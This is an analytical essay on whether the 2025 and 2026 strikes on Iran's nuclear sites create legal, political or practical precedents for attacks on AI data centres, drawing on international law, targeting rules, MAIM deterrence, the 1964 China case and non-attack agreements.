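The strikes on Iran did little to make an attack on AI facilities lawful, but an attacker would probably now expect milder political consequences for hitting a weak country. Most international lawyers reject the kind of preventive strike that Israel and the United States carried out in June 2025, yet neither country is known to have suffered a formal penalty. An attack on data centres in the United States or China would be far more dangerous because both have nuclear weapons. The American decision in 1964 not to bomb China's nuclear programme is a better precedent there.

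The Iran strikes are a weak legal precedent for attacking AI facilities but a stronger political and practical one. A legal precedent is an act that governments accept as lawful and can cite to justify the next one. A political precedent shows an attacker how others are likely to react, and a practical one shows that such an attack can work.

### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against another state, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *America's Airstrikes on Iran* explains. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".

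The ban on threats matters for MAIM, which relies on threats of sabotage. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening force is illegal whenever using it would be. A government that threatened to bomb a rival's data centres would therefore break the Charter by making the threat, unless the bombing itself would count as self-defence.

Lawyers disagree about how early self-defence can begin. On the strictest view, a state must wait until an attack has started, but most lawyers also accept force against an attack that is about to happen. The traditional test for such cases comes from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces burned an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later insisted that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for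 deliberation". A few governments and scholars would also allow preventive strikes against threats that may arise later.

Terry Gill, a professor of military law based in the Netherlands, gives the main objection to that wider view in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025). If a state could attack because a hostile country might one day become able to strike it, self-defence would be almost the same as preventive war. Gill also concludes that past raids have not created a special right to destroy weapons programmes. Even the United States considered the Osirak raid unlawful. Both sides kept quiet after the 2007 raid in Syria, and their silence does not show that governments accept a new rule.

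Gill allows that governments sometimes tolerate an illegal use of force, as many did with NATO's bombing over Kosovo in 1999 and perhaps with the Syrian raid. He thinks this requires that negotiation be practically hopeless and that the attacker use only the force needed to meet the emergency. He doubts that the June 2025 strikes qualified, since talks were still going on and Israel also killed Iran's military leaders.

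A strike on an AI project would face the same legal objection. Training a model is not an armed attack, even if the model might later give its owner overwhelming power. An attacker could argue that it had to act before superintelligence made resistance impossible. Israel made a similar "last window of opportunity" argument about an Iranian bomb. The argument about AI would concern a potentially greater danger but have weaker evidence, because nobody knows how close any given data centre is to producing superintelligence.

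### What protects nuclear sites

Twelve days after Israel bombed Osirak, all fifteen members of the Security Council, including the United States, voted to condemn the raid, according to the UN's voting record. The Council's *Resolution 487* (1981) called the raid a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and a serious threat to the whole system of IAEA inspections. It said Iraq was entitled to redress but imposed no sanctions on Israel.

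The New Region's *Iran urges UN to 'condemn' Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025) reports that Iran cited this resolution in its complaint to the UN. In 1981 the Council noted that Iraq had accepted inspections and that the IAEA had found them satisfactory. Iran's case differs in an important way, because the agency's board found it in breach of its inspection duties on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked. But such a breach does not give other states a right to bomb the country.

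The IAEA's General Conference, made up of its member states, also condemned such attacks in its 1985 resolution *Protection of Nuclear Installations Devoted to Peaceful Purposes Against Armed Attacks*. It resolved that any attack on a peaceful nuclear facility, or threat of one, violates the principles of the UN Charter. The conference passed another resolution in 1990 and recalled both in a 2009 decision. These resolutions have political weight but do not bind states, and in the 1985 text the conference urged governments to adopt binding rules. Because the resolutions cover only sites "devoted to peaceful purposes", an attacker can also deny that a site qualifies, as Israel and the United States did with Iran's.

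Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, is binding but covers only dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. It protects them, even when they are military targets, if an attack could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. A power station loses this protection only if its electricity regularly, significantly and directly supports military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support.

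The article would cover a working power station such as Bushehr, but not enrichment plants, conversion plants, research reactors or uranium stores, so it would not have protected Natanz, Fordow or Isfahan. In any case, Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to the treaty. No comparable rule singles out data centres, and bombing one would not release radiation. An argument for giving them special protection would have to rest on the hospitals, banks and other services that depend on them.

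### The arguments over June 2025

The United States Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025) claims that the United States acted in collective self-defence of Israel, after exhausting peaceful means, to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. It cites more than four decades of Iranian attacks and describes Israel's strikes as the latest stage of an existing armed conflict.

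Israel's letter of 17 June did not mention Article 51, as a Just Security article points out, but it described an "existential and imminent threat". The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* accepts that an Iranian attack was imminent and concludes that Israel acted lawfully. This argument is hard to sustain, because Iran had no nuclear weapon and nobody has published evidence that it was preparing a nuclear attack.

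Cohen and Shany, two Israeli legal scholars, make a better case in Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*. They agree that preventive strikes are illegal but argue that Israel and Iran were already at war, because Iran was supporting armed groups that attacked Israel almost daily and had itself fired missiles at Israel twice in 2024. If so, Israel did not need a new Iranian attack to justify escalating, though its strikes still had to be necessary and proportionate. They consider proportionality the hardest question.

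Marko Milanovic, another legal scholar, does not think Israel's claim to be answering an ongoing attack fits its leaders' stated purpose of stopping a future nuclear one. He also doubts that occasional missiles from Iran's allies could justify bombing nuclear sites and killing Iran's military leadership. The American claim is weaker still. *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (Opinio Juris, 2025) argues that it depends on Israel's, because Iran had not carried out an armed attack on the United States that could justify the raid.

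A contributor to the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law considers Israel's attack illegal but judges that Iran's counterattacks were punishment, which the law also forbids.

The American justification was no stronger in 2026. The United States again attacked during negotiations, and President Trump had no authorisation from Congress. *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) found that he presented no evidence that Iran was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The American ambassador, Waltz (2026), blamed Iran in a letter to the Security Council for refusing to negotiate in good faith. Finucane, a lawyer who once helped to draft such letters, called the letter unconvincing in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*. A later American statement, quoted in another Just Security article, again described the war as part of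 "an ongoing international armed conflict".

None of these arguments would create a general right to destroy dangerous technology. The United States and Israel relied on Iran's past attacks and threats, and the United States has no comparable history of armed conflict with China to cite. The argument that a strike belongs to an ongoing war is more likely to spread among countries that already exchange fire occasionally. If one of them treats every new strike as part of an old war, it can claim that attacking a data centre needs no new justification. It would then have to show only that the attack was necessary and proportionate and that the building was a lawful target.

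### When is a data centre a lawful target?

The law of armed conflict applies equally to both sides, whoever started the war. It divides every possible target into civilian objects, which it protects, and military objectives. A data centre is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage at the time.

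In Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Klonowska and Schmitt apply this test to the March 2026 drone strikes. Amazon's contract with the Pentagon would not be enough to make its Gulf sites lawful targets. The buildings Iran hit had to be serving an enemy's armed forces, or be expected to, and no public evidence shows that they were. The Pentagon generally requires its cloud suppliers to keep its data inside the United States or on its own premises. Klonowska and Schmitt think military use of the Gulf sites, if there was any, more likely involved running AI systems than storing data, because running them from farther away causes delays that matter in fast operations.

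Iran said it struck the centres to learn what role they played in supporting the enemy. That reason made its legal position worse, because an attacker has to establish a target's military role before it attacks and, in case of doubt, must presume that a building is civilian. If the centres were neither in military use nor almost certain to be, Iran broke the law.

If one of the buildings instead served both an army and a bank, the whole building would become a military objective under the prevailing view. The United States and Israel do not count damage to the bank's servers when judging whether the civilian harm is excessive, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does. In the ICRC's view, an attacker that could disable only the military servers, for example by hacking, would have to do that instead of bombing the building.

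Both sides would count foreseeable deaths in a hospital that lost its computer systems, but not inconvenience, such as customers being unable to see their bank balances. Backups also affect the calculation, because destroying one copy of military data gains the attacker little if others survive. Klonowska and Schmitt do not reach a verdict because so little information about the Amazon sites is public.

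Whether an AI training site is a lawful target may depend on when the training takes place. The Intercept asked Ioannis Kalpouzos, a legal scholar at Harvard, about an Amazon data centre in Indiana. Amazon runs 500,000 chips there that helped to build Claude, a model that American forces reportedly used against Iran. Kalpouzos said that past training would not make the site a target, but current training of a model in military use could. The table applies the test to several kinds of site during an existing war. The last row is an inference from the rule that the military advantage must not be speculative.

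| Data centre | Lawful target during a war? |
|---|---|
| Used only or mainly by armed forces | Generally yes |
| Shared, with known current military use | Yes, but lawyers disagree about how to count civilian servers |
| Commercial, with only suspected military use | No |
| Training a model that armed forces are using | Possibly, while the training continues |
| Trained such a model in the past | No, unless it has a new military use |
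| Training a general model that a rival fears | Hard to defend without a definite military use |

Governments could reduce the danger to civilians by keeping military work in separate buildings, as the law requires where feasible. South Korea did this with its defence data centre, and a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. The Pentagon has cloud regions reserved for its use, including Microsoft sites in Iowa and Virginia. But separation also shows an enemy where the military computers are.

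### What the attackers paid

Few governments defended the American raid in June 2025. At an emergency Security Council meeting on the day of the attack, only Israel clearly supported it, while Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone questioned or rejected its legality. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had already condemned Israel's attack. France and Germany were more sympathetic and reaffirmed Israel's right to self-defence. The US Senate voted 53 to 47 against advancing a bill to limit further hostilities.

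The contrast with 1981 is clearest at the IAEA. After the Osirak strike, the agency suspended technical assistance to Israel. In September 2025 Iran, China, Russia and others proposed a resolution condemning the June strikes, and American diplomats raised the possibility of cutting the agency's funding if the resolution passed and the agency moved to curtail Israel's rights. Iran withdrew the draft at the last minute, according to Ynetnews' *Iran pulls resolution banning strikes on nuclear sites after US push*. An American diplomat said it would have been "overwhelmingly defeated" in a vote, but that does not explain why Washington lobbied so hard against it.

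Iran had put off the proposal until the 2026 conference, where it called for a "zero-tolerance policy" on such attacks, according to Press TV's *Iran calls for 'zero-tolerance' policy on attacks against nuclear facilities at IAEA* (2026). The Russian news agency RIA Novosti reported that the conference could not agree on any of its five customary resolutions.

Iran has received most of the formal penalties. Its old UN sanctions returned in 2025, and in September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against the report, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers further action by the Council unlikely. Global Times' *China opposes US-pushed IAEA resolution on Iran, calls for return to dialogue* (2026) reports that China's representative blamed the two rounds of strikes for the breakdown in inspections.

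The attackers did suffer casualties. Iranian missiles killed Israelis in 2025, and The Intercept puts the official number of Americans killed or wounded in the 2026 war at more than 850. The attackers also lost the inspections that had shown them what Iran was doing. Soon after the first strikes, Grajewski reported that Iran's elite increasingly thought it had been a mistake to stay close to a bomb without building one.

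A government considering a strike on an AI project could conclude that a powerful country with a Security Council veto will escape formal punishment, at least if its victim is isolated. Iran was unusually isolated, and the IAEA had just found it in breach of its obligations. No inspector could make a similar finding about an AI laboratory, because no treaty limits what the laboratory may train.

### Who has called for force against AI projects?

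The best-known proposal to attack AI facilities came two years before the Iran strikes. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought they should fear war between nations less than a breach of the halt, because he expected superintelligence to kill everyone.

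Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a similar case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI researchers also published a draft treaty that year, which would limit training and monitor large collections of chips. As a last resort, it would allow members to sabotage or destroy hardware used for prohibited work. MAIM's supporters aim to deter rivals rather than enforce a ban.

A treaty would give an attack on AI facilities a better legal basis than Israel or the United States had in Iran, but only in some cases. Members could agree in advance to enforcement on their own territory. They could not waive the rights of a country that had refused to join, which is the case Yudkowsky was writing about. A strike there would need the Security Council's authorisation. The Council could authorise a strike on a small state's secret cluster, but not on one in the United States or China,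 since each could veto the resolution.

The Iran strikes give these proposals some practical support, because they showed that states will use force to stop a technology they fear. But if governments bomb facilities while negotiations are under way, other countries have less reason to trust a treaty whose members may use force.

### Why the United States did not bomb China in 1964

Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and Israel had already worn down its air defences. China's position in the early 1960s was more like that of a leading AI power today. It was a huge country whose programme the United States feared, and it could have responded to an attack by widening the war in Asia.

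William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the American debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). The prospect of a Chinese bomb alarmed President Kennedy, and in July 1963 his envoy to Moscow, Averell Harriman, sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about action to stop it. Khrushchev was not interested.

In 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against a strike because he thought that a Chinese bomb would not greatly change the balance of power, that the United States might not know where all the important plants were, and that China could rebuild. On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, preferring to let China test its bomb. They agreed to explore joint action with the Soviet Union, but none followed this time either. China tested its bomb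 on 16 October.

The planner was right to doubt the intelligence. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. A raid on the suspected plutonium plant might have left the source of the bomb's uranium untouched.

The case against attacking China's nuclear programme in 1964 therefore rested on uncertain intelligence, the short delay an attack would achieve, a serious risk of war and a judgement that the danger was tolerable. The first three reasons apply at least as strongly to an attack on American or Chinese AI facilities, and both countries now have nuclear weapons. Supporters of MAIM would dispute that the danger is tolerable. They believe that sole control of superintelligence would overturn the balance of power, whereas Robert Johnson did not expect a few Chinese bombs to do so. If they are right, the restraint of 1964 is less reassuring,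 because a government might accept far greater risks to avoid permanent defeat.

AI facilities in countries without nuclear weapons are easier targets. A state could, as Iran did, damage an American company's computing in the Gulf without attacking American territory. The strikes on Iran and the attacks on Amazon both suggest that such sites are in more danger than those in Indiana or Guizhou, though an attacker would still risk American retaliation.

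### Could rivals promise not to attack?

India and Pakistan tried the opposite approach on 31 December 1988, when they signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Pakistan had feared a raid on its enrichment plant at Kahuta for years. Each country promised not to carry out, encourage or take part in any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's installations. The agreement covers enrichment plants, research reactors and stores of radioactive material, which Article 56 does not. It took effect in 1991, and the two governments have exchanged lists of their installations with coordinates every 1 January since 1992, including after they fought in 1999 and 2025.

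The agreement has no inspectors and no penalties, so it could be copied quickly. The United States and China would reveal little by listing their largest data centres, which analysts can already find in satellite images. They would also need to protect power and cooling equipment, since attackers disabled Natanz partly by destroying its electricity supply. Mazarr, the RAND researcher who opposes MAIM, has proposed a mutual promise not to attack AI projects.

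Such a promise would be harder to keep for data centres than for nuclear plants. India and Pakistan share a border, and either could suffer from the fallout of its own attack. Sabotage of a training run leaves no fallout and may look like a software fault, so neither side could be sure that the other was keeping the promise. Neither government would want to spare data centres that were helping its enemy to fight. A pact could be limited to sites without military work, but then each side would need a way to check what the other's computers were doing.

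Governments could agree not to attack listed data centres as long as the owners let inspectors verify what is trained there. Rivals would have a reason to accept this because they could see that a protected site was not being used for the project they feared. Iran's experience would make such an agreement harder to reach. The IAEA was inspecting Natanz and Fordow until days before the bombing, and Iranian officials have since accused the agency of passing on information that helped the attackers.
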